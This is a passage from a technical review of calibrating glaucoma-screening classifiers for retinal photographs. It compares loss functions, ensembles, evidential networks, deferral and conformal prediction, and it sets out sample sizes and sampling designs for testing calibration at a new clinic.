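The choice of correction depends on how the scores are wrong and on how many local people have a known diagnosis. The numbers in the table are rough and assume random sampling at a prevalence of 3.5%. At 1%, finding the same number of cases takes three and a half times as many people. The figure for isotonic regression is based on the 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues suggest for a precise calibration curve. If the errors in the scores differ between cameras or patient groups, each camera or group needs its own correction and sample.

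| Fault | Method | Local people with a known diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prevalence differs, and the effective training prevalence is known | Prevalence correction | None with a good outside estimate of prevalence, otherwise 200 to 500 |
| All scores are too high or too low, for unknown reasons | Intercept-only update | About 500 (18 cases) |
| Scores are too extreme on the developer's own data, and the site has the same prevalence and similar images | Temperature scaling on the developer's data | None to fit it |
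| Scores are too extreme on the developer's own data, and the prevalence differs | Temperature scaling on the developer's data, then prevalence correction | As for prevalence correction |
| Both the level and the spread of the scores are wrong at the site | Platt scaling | 1,000 to 2,000 (35 to 70 cases) |
| The calibration curve has a shape that Platt scaling cannot fit | Isotonic regression | About 5,700 (200 cases) |
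| The network ranks local eyes poorly | None of these; retrain or replace the network | Enough to measure the AUC |

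## Training networks to give better probabilities

Recalibration corrects the scores of a trained network, but developers can also try to prevent miscalibration by softening the labels, changing the loss, or averaging several predictions for each photograph. Most of these methods require access to the network or its training data, so a clinic that has bought a system usually cannot apply them. They mainly address overconfidence, and none uses the local prevalence of glaucoma. A network trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes therefore still needs a prevalence correction before a screening programme can treat its scores as risks.

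### Label smoothing and confidence penalties

Label smoothing counters the pull of cross-entropy towards extreme scores by replacing each label y with a softer target,

t = (1 − s) × y + s × (1 − y)

where s is a small number chosen by the developer. With s = 0.05, the targets are 0.95 for diseased eyes and 0.05 for healthy ones. The loss on a diseased eye is then lowest at a score of 0.95, or a logit of 2.9, and rises again beyond it.

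The softer targets also change the ideal score for the network to learn. Among eyes with a true risk p, the average target is s + (1 − 2s) × p, or 0.05 + 0.9p in this example. An eye with a 50% risk still gets 0.50, but an eye with a 5% risk gets 0.095 and one with a 1% risk gets 0.059. No ideal score is below 0.05, so a programme that applied a 5% threshold directly to these scores would refer everyone. Real networks overfit and produce scores that are too extreme. Smoothing pushes scores the other way, so the two errors may roughly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

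A confidence penalty adds to the loss a term that grows as scores approach 0 or 1. Some versions penalise every extreme score, and others penalise only those that favour the wrong class.

### The CC-LS loss

Vijayan, Prasad and Srinivasan (2024), in *Advancing Glaucoma Diagnosis*, combined label smoothing (s = 0.05) with a penalty for healthy eyes that score above an upper limit and diseased eyes that score below a lower one. They call this loss confidence-calibrated label smoothing (CC-LS). The penalty equals the distance beyond the limit, which is small compared with the rest of the loss. With the paper's example limits of 0.9 and 0.1, a healthy eye that scores 0.99 has a smoothed cross-entropy of about 4.4 and a penalty of 0.09. Label smoothing therefore probably accounts for most of any effect, although the study did not test the two parts separately.

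The team trained the same standard network with each of three losses: ordinary cross-entropy, CC-LS, and focal loss, which gives less weight to eyes that the network already classifies well. The photographs for training and validation came from ORIGA, REFUGE and the team's own collection, and about 46% of them showed glaucoma. The test set contained 47,913 normal photographs and 1,629 with glaucoma, a prevalence of 3.3%.

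| Loss | Brier score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.195 | 76% | 78% |
| Focal loss | 0.145 | 78% | 77% |
| CC-LS | 0.098 | 81% | 80% |

The paper's table of Brier scores does not name a dataset, but 0.098 almost certainly refers to this test set because, according to the text, all the quantitative results are based on it. CC-LS halved the Brier score compared with cross-entropy, but its score is still three times as high as the 0.032 that would result from ignoring the photographs and predicting the prevalence for every one.

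The specificity supports this reading. If the team used a threshold of 0.5, about 9,580 healthy eyes scored above it, and each adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Those eyes alone would raise the Brier score to at least 0.048. Only about 12% of the eyes above the threshold had glaucoma.

The paper also shows a calibration curve for CC-LS and describes it as close to the diagonal. Calibrated scores cannot have a worse Brier score than a constant prediction, so the curve and the Brier score cannot both be correct for this test set. Perhaps the curve comes from a more balanced sample. Most of the error probably comes from the difference between 46% and 3.3% prevalence. The study did not try a prevalence correction, which would subtract about 3.2 from every logit, a far larger change than any of the three losses could be expected to make.

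### Labels from several graders

Label smoothing softens the labels of clear and doubtful photographs equally. If several people have graded each photograph, developers can instead train the network to predict the share of graders who saw glaucoma, which softens only the labels of photographs on which the graders disagreed.

A network's ideal score depends on whether its training labels are averages of ophthalmologists' opinions or majority votes. Suppose 10% of ophthalmologists would call a certain kind of disc glaucomatous. At least two of three randomly chosen ophthalmologists would do so only about 3% of the time, so a network trained on majority votes should learn to give such discs a score of about 0.03. A network trained on averages should give them 0.10.

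In *Data-Centric Label Smoothing for Explainable Glaucoma Screening from Eye Fundus Images*, Galdran and González Ballester (2024) set training targets that gave more weight to the most experienced grader. If the first two graders disagreed and a specialist decided that the eye had glaucoma, the target probability of glaucoma was 0.85. If the decision was glaucoma but one grader had called the photograph ungradable, the target was 0.9. Over five training runs, mean sensitivity at 95% specificity was 93.3% with these targets, 93.0% with the final labels alone, and 92.2% with uniform smoothing. Uniform smoothing was worse than the final labels in all five runs. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity measures how well a classifier ranks eyes, and the study did not measure calibration.

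### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each photograph through the network many times, and average the scores. The spread of the scores serves as a measure of uncertainty.

For example, five runs might give one eye scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.42, and another eye 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Both means are 0.79, but the standard deviation is 0.21 for the first eye and 0.01 for the second. The first eye's score depends heavily on which parts of the network are active, while the second eye's score is stable and is below 1 because the photograph could belong to either class.

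A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. This takes more computation, but the predictions of separate networks tend to differ more than those from repeated runs of a single network.

Averaging improves the Brier score whenever the predictions differ. For a single eye with outcome y,

(mean score − y)² = mean of (score − y)² − variance of the scores

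so the Brier score of the average equals the average Brier score of the members minus their mean variance. This does not guarantee better calibration. Suppose that half of the eyes have glaucoma, and two calibrated networks each give an eye either 0.2 or 0.8, with independent errors among diseased eyes and among healthy ones. When both give 0.8, the odds of glaucoma are 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 94%, but the mean score is still 0.80. Averaging makes overconfident networks better calibrated and calibrated networks underconfident. It also leaves untouched any error that all the members share, such as a wrong prevalence.

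### V-ViT

Jeong and colleagues combined grader-averaged labels with dropout in a network called V-ViT, which uses photographs of both of a patient's eyes to score one eye. RETFound, with its weights fixed, extracts features from each photograph, and further layers combine these features. The final layers make 16 predictions with dropout on. During training, the network also predicts the patient's age and sex, and an extra term in the loss pushes the spread of the 16 predictions towards the spread of the ophthalmologists' opinions.

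The team used 3,446 samples from a Korean institution for training and validation, and 384 for testing. The table includes a version of Vijayan and colleagues' method that the team ran on the same data.

| Network | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.859 |
| Vijayan and colleagues' method | 0.048 | 0.110 | 0.840 |
| V-ViT, one eye | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.884 |
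| V-ViT, both eyes | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.893 |
| V-ViT, both eyes and dropout | 0.021 | 0.092 | 0.886 |
| Full V-ViT | 0.021 | 0.088 | 0.896 |

V-ViT's ECE of 0.021 is hardly different from the 0.024 of a plain ResNet50, an older image network, although the paper presents V-ViT as the best calibrated. Changing the diagnosis of one of the 384 eyes in the test set can change the ECE by 1/384, or 0.0026, which is about the difference between the two networks. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would average an ECE of about 0.03 on a test set of this size. V-ViT's improvements in Brier score and AUC are larger and suggest that it ranks eyes better. The published sensitivities imply that 68 of the 384 eyes had glaucoma, of which V-ViT found 35 and ResNet50 found 31.

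In a second experiment, the team trained the network on 378 images from PAPILA, a Spanish dataset, and tested it on the other 42, about eight of which showed glaucoma. The ECE was 0.109 for V-ViT and 0.114 for Vijayan and colleagues' method, a smaller difference than the 0.024 by which one changed diagnosis could move either value. The experiment shows that the design also works on Spanish photographs after training on them. Although the paper calls PAPILA an external dataset, the experiment did not test whether the network trained on Korean photographs would give well-calibrated scores in Spain.

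### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs two numbers for each photograph, α and β, both at least 1. They define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each probability of glaucoma is. The score is its mean, α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α + β grows. If α and β are both 1, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If both are 50, the probability is almost certainly near one half. The score is 0.5 in both cases, but the second is based on much more evidence.

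The usual measure of uncertainty is 2/(α + β), which is 1 for the first eye and 0.02 for the second. Tan and Wang replaced it with the entropy of the diagnosis, averaged over the Beta distribution. For a probability p, entropy is −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The average is 0.50 for the first eye and 0.69 for the second, even though the second has more evidence. This average measures how ambiguous the photograph looks and does not rise when evidence is scarce. Tan and Wang's loss adds a penalty when the network is wrong and the entropy is low.

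They trained small networks on 4,000 AIROGS photographs from each class, tested them on 385 from each class, and repeated the comparison on RIM-ONE. The table gives the ECE with ten equal-count bins. The last column gives the AUC for separating AIROGS photographs from those of another dataset using the AIROGS-trained networks' uncertainty measure.

| Method | ECE, AIROGS | ECE, RIM-ONE | AUC for unfamiliar images |
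|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.82 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.82 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.81 |
| Evidential, usual measure | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.75 |
| Evidential, average entropy | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.87 |

The evidential network with the new penalty had the lowest ECE on both datasets and needs only one network instead of ten. But even a perfectly calibrated network would average an ECE of about 0.02 on 770 photographs, so the test cannot reliably distinguish 0.019 from 0.025. The drop from the uncorrected 0.054 to either value is more convincing. The small effect of temperature scaling is odd, because the fitted temperature of 1.71 changes the scores considerably. Perhaps the log odds were not all off by the same factor, which is the only kind of error a temperature can correct.

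The comparison also somewhat favoured the evidential networks. The team tuned the weights of their loss over four orders of magnitude, and on RIM-ONE they took the validation photographs from the test set. All methods had similar Brier scores, between 0.05 and 0.09.

Half of the AIROGS test photographs showed glaucoma, so the low ECE would not hold in a screening programme without a prevalence correction. Tan and Wang used the other datasets only to test whether the networks could detect unfamiliar photographs. They did not report calibration on those datasets.

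A larger benchmark, *Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening* (2026), found much less benefit from dropout and ensembles. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues assembled more than 114,000 glaucoma photographs from public datasets and trained only a final layer on top of two pretrained networks. The table shows ECE for glaucoma.

| Method | General network (DINOv2) | Retinal network (RETFound-Green) |
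|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| Ensemble of five final layers | 0.164 | 0.132 |
| Average over 20 altered copies | 0.059 | 0.086 |

The members of these ensembles shared everything except the final layer, so they probably made mostly the same errors. Tan and Wang's ten networks could differ more. The benchmark's loss also gave extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts all the members' scores in the same direction. The method in the last row runs the network on slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the photograph and averages the results. It helped a lot for glaucoma, but for diabetic retinopathy it raised the general network's ECE from 0.045 to 0.063.

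### Scores that are not extreme enough

Methods that reduce overconfidence can make a network underconfident. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) trained QICAF-Net to classify photographs as cataract, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or normal. On 633 test photographs, its accuracy was 0.94 but its mean confidence was 0.65. The ECE was 0.289, and no photograph received a probability above 0.716 for any class.

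They suggest that label smoothing and focal loss caused this. Smoothing alone is unlikely to explain it, because the target for the correct class would usually still be about 0.93 with their setting of 0.1 and four classes. Focal loss has a stronger effect. It multiplies the loss on each eye by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ was 2 in this study. With two classes and γ = 2, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 0.25 for eyes with a true risk of 5%, and at 0.15 for eyes with a true risk of 1%. QICAF-Net's training also blended pairs of photographs and their labels, which softens the targets further.

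Mukhoti and colleagues developed their version of focal loss for large networks that overfit, where it can offset overconfidence by pulling predicted probabilities towards the middle. When Jebeli and colleagues tried it on the general network, the ECE for glaucoma rose from 0.171 to 0.277. They trained only one layer, which limits overfitting, so there was probably little overconfidence to offset.

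The choice of loss may matter little if someone recalibrates the scores afterwards. Ullah and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy. Its ECE was 0.055, a fifth that of the network trained with their loss for rare diseases, but after Platt scaling the two networks were almost equally well calibrated.

### Deferring doubtful photographs

Software can also use uncertainty measures to sort photographs, handling the clear ones itself and deferring the others to a clinician. This is worthwhile only if the deferred photographs include a large share of those the software would get wrong, and calibration does not guarantee that.

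In this invented example, three networks each classify 900 of 1,000 eyes correctly. A clinician can review 250 photographs and receives the ones with the lowest confidence, or a random 250 if all have the same confidence.

| Network | Confidence and accuracy, 250 deferred eyes | Confidence and accuracy, other 750 eyes | ECE | Errors among the other 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0 | 75 |
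| B | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 0.55 and 0.66 | 0.70 and 0.98 | 0.24 | 15 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but deferral helps much more with B because its errors are concentrated among the eyes it classifies with low confidence. Deferral works just as well with C as with B, even though C is badly calibrated. Calibration matters if the programme defers photographs below a fixed probability. Deferring everything with a confidence below 0.8 would send the clinician no photographs from A, 250 from B and all 1,000 from C. The same rule would defer every photograph that QICAF-Net scored.

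In published results too, the method with the lower ECE was not always better at selecting which photographs to defer. In Jebeli and colleagues' benchmark, averaging over altered copies lowered the retinal network's ECE for glaucoma from 0.127 to 0.086. But after the most uncertain 10% of photographs were deferred, the error rate among the rest was 13.4%, compared with 9.8% using a single prediction and its confidence. The spread between ensemble members identified errors less well than simple confidence for all three diseases and every network. Sourav and colleagues compared two ways of combining their networks on RFMiD. The one with the worse ECE, 0.083 against 0.046, had the best results when the system could decline to classify uncertain photographs.

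Older glaucoma studies often report only that uncertainty is higher when the network is wrong. *Detecting glaucoma from multi-modal data using probabilistic deep learning* (2022) found this for networks that read photographs and visual fields. *A framework for robust glaucoma detection* (Zarean, Tajally and colleagues, 2024) reports that dropout and ensembles flagged most wrong diagnoses on three small public datasets. The number of correct diagnoses flagged matters just as much to a clinic, because a clinician has to look at every flagged case.

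A prevalence correction can change which eyes have the lowest confidence, whereas temperature scaling cannot, because it preserves the order of the scores' distances from 0.5. In the earlier screening example with 3.5% prevalence, a raw score of 0.5 looks most uncertain, but "healthy" would be right 96.5% of the time. The diagnosis is most uncertain at a raw score of 0.965. A deferral programme meant to avoid wrong diagnoses would therefore select the wrong eyes if it deferred those with raw scores near 0.5.

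A screening programme usually has a different aim. If it refers people at a risk of 5% or more, someone with a 50% risk clearly needs a referral, however uncertain the diagnosis is. The difficult decisions are those near 5%. Deferral then works like the middle band in the earlier three-action example, and the programme needs calibrated scores to find that band.

Error rates can also make deferral look better than it is. In the benchmark, the best method could let the software handle 61% of glaucoma photographs with a 5% error rate. At a prevalence of 3.5%, software that called everyone healthy would have a 3.5% error rate without deferring anybody. An evaluation should therefore count missed cases and false referrals separately, and include the clinician's errors on deferred photographs.

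### Ungradable photographs in AIROGS

A photograph that is blurred or does not show the optic disc may also need a retake or a clinician's review. A network can still be confident about such a photograph. If it has learned to associate a large cup with glaucoma, it may give a low score when no cup is visible.

The AIROGS competition tested whether software could recognise ungradable photographs without having trained on any. De Vente and colleagues required each algorithm to output one score for glaucoma and another for ungradability. The best team reached an AUC of 0.99 for ungradability.

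The three highest-ranked teams all checked whether software could find the optic disc. The winner also segmented the blood vessels, and one of the two teams tied for second trained an additional classifier on 600 poor photographs hand-picked from the training set. Entries that relied on the uncertainty of the glaucoma prediction ranked lower overall. The entries using evidential uncertainty and ensemble variance tied for 11th of 14 places, and one using Monte Carlo dropout came 13th. The overall ranking also counted how well each algorithm detected glaucoma, so it does not compare these methods alone. Still, checking directly for the disc seems safer.

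Ungradable photographs are rarer in practice than in the test set, because the organisers added extra ones. Ungradable photographs made up 1.4% of the full AIROGS dataset, partly because three photographs of each eye were routinely taken. The human graders recognised ungradable photographs with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. Software with the same sensitivity and specificity that checked 10,000 photographs would reject 131 of the 138 ungradable ones, but also 296 gradable ones. Most rejections would therefore be unnecessary, which is acceptable if the patient is still in front of the camera but expensive if the patient needs another appointment.

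### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a study of prostate biopsies, describes the four possible sets when there are two classes. For glaucoma, these would be "healthy" alone, "glaucoma" alone, both, or neither. A programme can defer everyone whose set contains both diagnoses or neither.

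The simplest version uses a sample of labelled photographs held out from training. For each photograph, the evaluator calculates one minus the network's probability for the correct diagnosis. With 199 photographs and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 180th smallest of these values (0.9 × 200). If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A glaucoma probability of 0.1 then gives only "healthy", 0.9 gives only "glaucoma", and anything from 0.3 to 0.7 gives both. If the cut-off were 0.4, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.6, so a glaucoma probability of 0.5 would give neither.

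This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from observed results. Jebeli and colleagues aimed for 90% and reached between 86% and 95% across diseases and methods. Their published percentages imply 584 test photographs for glaucoma and about 146 for setting the cut-off. With samples of that size, chance alone would put most results between 85% and 95%. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically study set size, so their benchmark does not show how many people a clinician would have to see. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) also reached its targets on retinal photographs and found that more accurate networks tended to produce smaller sets.

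The 90% applies to everyone together, a serious weakness when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 3.5%, giving every person the set "healthy" would be right 96.5% of the time and miss every case of glaucoma. A programme can avoid this by calculating separate cut-offs from people with and without glaucoma. The glaucoma cut-off would then include "glaucoma" in the sets of about 90% of people with the disease, but 1,000 labelled people would provide only 35 cases to calculate it from.

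The guarantee also requires new photographs to come from the same population as the labelled ones. A cut-off chosen on the developer's data can fail when the camera or patients change, just as a fitted temperature can, and the network's sets would look no different.

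## Testing and monitoring calibration at a new site

Before a clinic that buys a glaucoma classifier uses its scores to refer patients, it has to find out how those scores relate to disease in local patients. It can start by running the software without acting on the scores, examining a sample of the people photographed, and comparing the results with the scores. If the scores don't match the results, the clinic recalibrates them and tests the corrected scores on new people. It keeps checking the scores once they are in use, because a new camera or a different mix of patients can make the correction wrong. Examinations account for most of the cost, so the main decisions are how many people to examine and which ones.

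### Running the software silently

During the silent run, staff photograph people as they will in the real programme, and usual care continues. The clinic records each person's age and unrounded score, the camera and the software version, and counts the photographs the software rejects. The examiners should not see the scores. An examiner who knows an eye scored 0.9 may read a doubtful visual field as glaucoma, which would make high scores look more accurate than they are.

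Before testing calibration, the clinic should write down what counts as glaucoma, how to classify suspected cases, whether a score applies to an eye or a person, and how large a calibration error it would accept. The best reference standard is a full examination with a visual field test and OCT. Opinions on photographs cost less but depend heavily on who gives them. Nguyen, Iyengar and colleagues, in *Comparison of Deep Learning and Clinician Performance for Detecting Referable Glaucoma* (2025), compared individual clinicians with a panel of three specialists who graded the same photographs. The clinicians' sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.99 and their specificity from 0.68 to 0.98. If 3% of people were referable according to the panel, a clinician with a specificity of 0.68 would call at least 31% referable. If the clinic used that clinician's opinions as its reference, scores that matched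 the panel's opinion would look ten times too low.

### How many people to examine

The simplest target is the ratio of observed to expected cases, O/E. If the clinic examines N people at a prevalence π, the number of cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of sqrt(Nπ(1 − π)). Dividing by the expected number of cases gives

standard error of ln(O/E) ≈ sqrt((1 − π) / number of cases)

To know the ratio to within a factor of 1.2, the clinic needs a standard error of ln(1.2)/1.96, or 0.093, on the log scale. At a prevalence of 3%, this requires 0.97/0.093², or about 112 cases, and finding that many takes about 3,700 people. This calculation treats the expected number of cases as fixed, which is somewhat cautious.

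| Prevalence | O/E within a factor of 1.2 | O/E within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,400 people (114 cases) | 2,300 people (23 cases) |
| 3% | 3,700 people (112 cases) | 760 people (23 cases) |
| 10% | 1,040 people (104 cases) | 210 people (21 cases) |

Greater precision quickly requires an impractical number of patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on predicting complications of ovarian cancer surgery, calculates that an interval 0.2 wide would require 18,839 patients if the outcome affects 2% of them.

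Many clinics can probably accept the looser target. In the earlier example with a 5% threshold, a twofold error in the prevalence estimate reduced the net benefit by only about 4%. A clinic that uses the scores only for referral could therefore start with 760 people. A clinic that tells patients their risk, or has few specialist appointments, has more reason to aim for a factor of 1.2.

Estimating the calibration slope usually requires more cases than estimating the O/E ratio, and the slope's precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model for patients admitted with covid-19, with an AUC of 0.77, where estimating O/E to within 0.11 requires 182 events and estimating the slope to within 0.15 requires 408. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell,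 Archer and colleagues (2021) found that for a model that predicts blood clots, the 95% interval for the slope averaged 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 with 200.

The better a network separates eyes with glaucoma from eyes without it, the fewer cases a site needs to estimate its calibration slope to a given precision. With 112 cases at 3% prevalence, a site could estimate the slope of the example network, with an AUC of 0.95, to within about 0.13. If the network's AUC at the new site were 0.80, the margin would be about 0.17. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives simple formulas for such calculations that assume normally distributed logits.

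A calibration curve needs the most data because each part of it depends mainly on the people whose predicted risks fall in that range. Among 3,700 people, the example network would give about 450 a risk between 2% and 10%, and about 20 of them would have glaucoma (4.4%, 95% interval 2.9% to 6.7%). Even a study this large could not show whether the true frequency of glaucoma in that band is above or below a 5% threshold.

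Riley and colleagues suggest simulating a hundred studies of the planned size, with perfectly calibrated scores, and drawing their calibration curves on one plot. When they did this for the covid-19 model with 100 patients per study, the observed frequency at a predicted risk of 0.9 ranged from about 0.6 to 1. With 949 patients, the curves mostly stayed within a range 0.05 to 0.15 wide. The clinic can use such a plot to decide whether the spread near its own threshold is tolerable.

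### Examining more of the high scorers

The clinic can reach the same precision with far fewer examinations by sampling high scorers more heavily, as in the earlier method for estimating prevalence, and weighting each person examined by the number of people photographed whom they represent. The table shows one such design for the example network, with 6,300 people photographed and a prevalence of 3%.

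| Predicted risk | Photographed | Examined | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 5,135 | 600 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 2% to 10% | 762 | 350 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 10% or more | 403 | 400 | 137 | 1.0 |

The 1,350 examinations give an estimate of O/E about as precise as 3,700 examinations in a simple random sample would. They should find about 155 cases, for a weighted total of about 189, or 3% of 6,300. Without the weights, the prevalence would appear to be 11.5%, and any recalibration fitted to the sample would make everyone's predicted risk far too high.

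A clinic that doesn't yet trust the predicted risks can define the bands by rank, for example the lowest 82% of scores, the next 12% and the top 6%, and draw people at random within each band. It has to invite more people than it needs to examine. In Los Angeles, 65% of the people referred for suspected glaucoma completed their examination, and at that rate 1,350 examinations would take about 2,060 invitations. Even with the extra invitations, the results will be biased if people who stay away have glaucoma more or less often than those who come.

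### When only referred people have examinations

Testing calibration only on referred people causes verification bias. Clinics already have diagnoses for these people, so the test needs no special sample. But people below the referral threshold have no diagnosis, so the glaucoma cases among them are missing from the data.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 300 of whom have glaucoma. The example network, perfectly calibrated, refers 1,043 people at a 5% threshold, including 248 of the cases. If the clinic counts everyone who was not referred as healthy, it records 248 cases against the 300 predicted. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) is then 0.83, and the scores look too high. Lowering the scores to match would reduce referrals, so the clinic would find fewer cases the next year and conclude that the scores were still too high.

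Analysing only the 1,043 referred people avoids this error. Their predicted risks average 24%, and 24% of them have glaucoma. The comparison is fair because the score alone determined who was examined. But it doesn't test calibration below the threshold. If the classifier gave a hundred people with glaucoma scores near zero because of a new camera, none of them would be in these data.

The comparison is biased when something other than the score also leads to an examination. The Lisbon programme referred some people with low scores because they had high eye pressure, and 3 of the 14 who came had glaucoma. A calibration curve based on them would show a 21% risk of glaucoma at low scores, because it would leave out all low scorers with normal pressure.

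Statistical corrections for verification bias need some people with negative results to have been examined. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 people in a cancer screening programme. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among people with a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The standard correction assumes that the biopsied people are typical of everyone with the same scan result, so the estimate is about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

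The corrected figure depends on those five cancers. It would be 77% with two cancers instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test, mostly people with high results. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A correction therefore cannot replace examining enough people with low scores.

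The best remedy is to examine a random sample of low scorers, as the design above does with 600 people. If none of the 600 had glaucoma, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number examined), or about 26 cases among the 5,135 people in the band. Later hospital records can reveal some of the missed cases, but only those diagnosed since.

People who miss their appointments cause a similar problem at high scores. The Los Angeles programme referred 817 people for suspected glaucoma between 2016 and 2018. Of the 534 who completed the examination, 131 (25%) had glaucoma. The share among all 817 could be from 16%, if none of the absent people had it, to 51%, if all of them did. Phoning a random sample of the absent people and offering them another appointment would narrow this range. In a Slovenian study of glaucoma referrals from diabetic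 screening, *Relative Importance of Glaucoma-Referral Indicators in Retinal Images*, 40% dropped out. Attenders and non-attenders were similar in age and sex, which is reassuring but doesn't show that glaucoma was equally common in both groups.

### A local test in Los Angeles

Nguyen and colleagues tested their network on patients from the programme that plans to use it. Los Angeles County's public health service photographs about 1,750 people with diabetes a month, and its optometrists look for a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.6 or more. The team trained the network on 5,616 patients and tested it on 500 others from the same programme, including poor-quality photographs that were still gradable. Against a panel of specialists, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and, at a threshold of 0.50, a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.83.

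This is a good test of how the network ranks local patients, but a weak test of calibration. The team chose the test patients so that half had referable glaucoma according to the optometrists, compared with 37% of the patients used for development. The calibration curve, in a supplement, describes this balanced sample. At a threshold of 0.50, 84% of the flagged patients were referable. At a prevalence of 3%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 14% would be.

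A balanced sample is still usable if the local prevalence is known. At a prevalence of 3%, each patient without referable glaucoma must count 32 times as much as each patient with it. The slope does not need this weighting, because choosing patients by their diagnosis changes only the constant in the regression. But the weighted curve at high scores would depend on the few patients without referable glaucoma who scored high, because each would count as 32 patients.

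The scores also predict how the disc looks to an optometrist, not whether the patient has glaucoma. Only about a quarter of the people referred and examined under the earlier programme had glaucoma. The team mention that recalibration can keep probabilities accurate in a new population, but they did not test this in one.

*Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* tested software on a smartphone camera against a stronger reference standard, a full examination by a glaucoma specialist. Of the 213 participants, 129 had glaucoma, 33 were suspects and 51 were neither. Specificity was 94%, but with so few healthy people the 95% confidence interval ran from 84% to 99%. If 3% of people in a screening programme had glaucoma or were suspects, the PPV would be 15% at the lower limit and 70% at the upper limit.

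### Testing the corrected scores on new people

If the scores are miscalibrated, the clinic corrects them with one of the methods described earlier, then needs to test the corrected scores on people whose data were not used to fit the correction. An intercept-only update makes O/E exactly 1 in the people used to fit it, however small the sample, so that result is not evidence that the scores will be calibrated in anyone else.

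Cross-validation can reduce the number of examinations needed, because the same patients are used to fit and test the correction. Otabor and colleagues divided their heart patients into five groups and corrected the scores in each group with Platt scaling fitted to the other four. This shows whether the fit depends too much on particular patients, but not whether the correction still holds the following year.

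A second sample can be smaller than the first. A random sample of 760 people, with about 23 cases, would show whether the corrected scores are wrong by more than a factor of about 1.5. It would also reveal simple mistakes, such as adding the constant instead of subtracting it or forgetting the sampling weights. If the new results differ clearly from the old ones, the clinic should look for a change in the cameras or patients before it fits another correction.

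### Calibration within groups

A classifier can appear well calibrated overall when errors in different groups cancel. Suppose a programme photographs 5,000 people with each of two cameras, and 150 people in each group have glaucoma. The scores predict 225 cases for the first camera and 75 for the second, so the predicted total of 300 matches the actual total. If each camera's error is the same factor at every score, a 5% referral threshold corresponds to an actual risk of 3.3% for the first camera and 10% for the second.

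The camera is an obvious thing to check at a new site. Sourav and colleagues found that healthy eyes in REFUGE scored higher on photographs from the new camera, which is why specificity fell so much. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) compared two makes of camera within BRSET, a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs. Image quality differed between them, and the gap in performance varied by disease. Changing the classifier on top of the pretrained network made less difference than changing the camera.

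Age, ancestry and severe short-sightedness also matter, since they affect how common glaucoma is or how the disc looks. Few clinics can test each group precisely. If very short-sighted people make up a tenth of a random sample of 3,700 and have glaucoma at the same rate as everyone else, only about 11 of them will have it, which is enough to estimate their O/E only to within a factor of 1.8. The clinic can examine extra people from the groups it is most worried about, again weighting the results. It can also fit one slope for everyone and a separate constant for each group, which needs fewer cases than recalibrating each group separately. Fitting separate constants by ancestry raises ethical and legal questions that fitting them by camera does not.

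Testing many groups produces false alarms. If ten separate groups are all perfectly calibrated, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will wrongly indicate miscalibration. A model can also be miscalibrated for a combination of groups, such as older women photographed with one camera. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) uses a statistical test that searches for such combinations without requiring them to be specified in advance. This test suits large datasets better than a sample with 112 cases.

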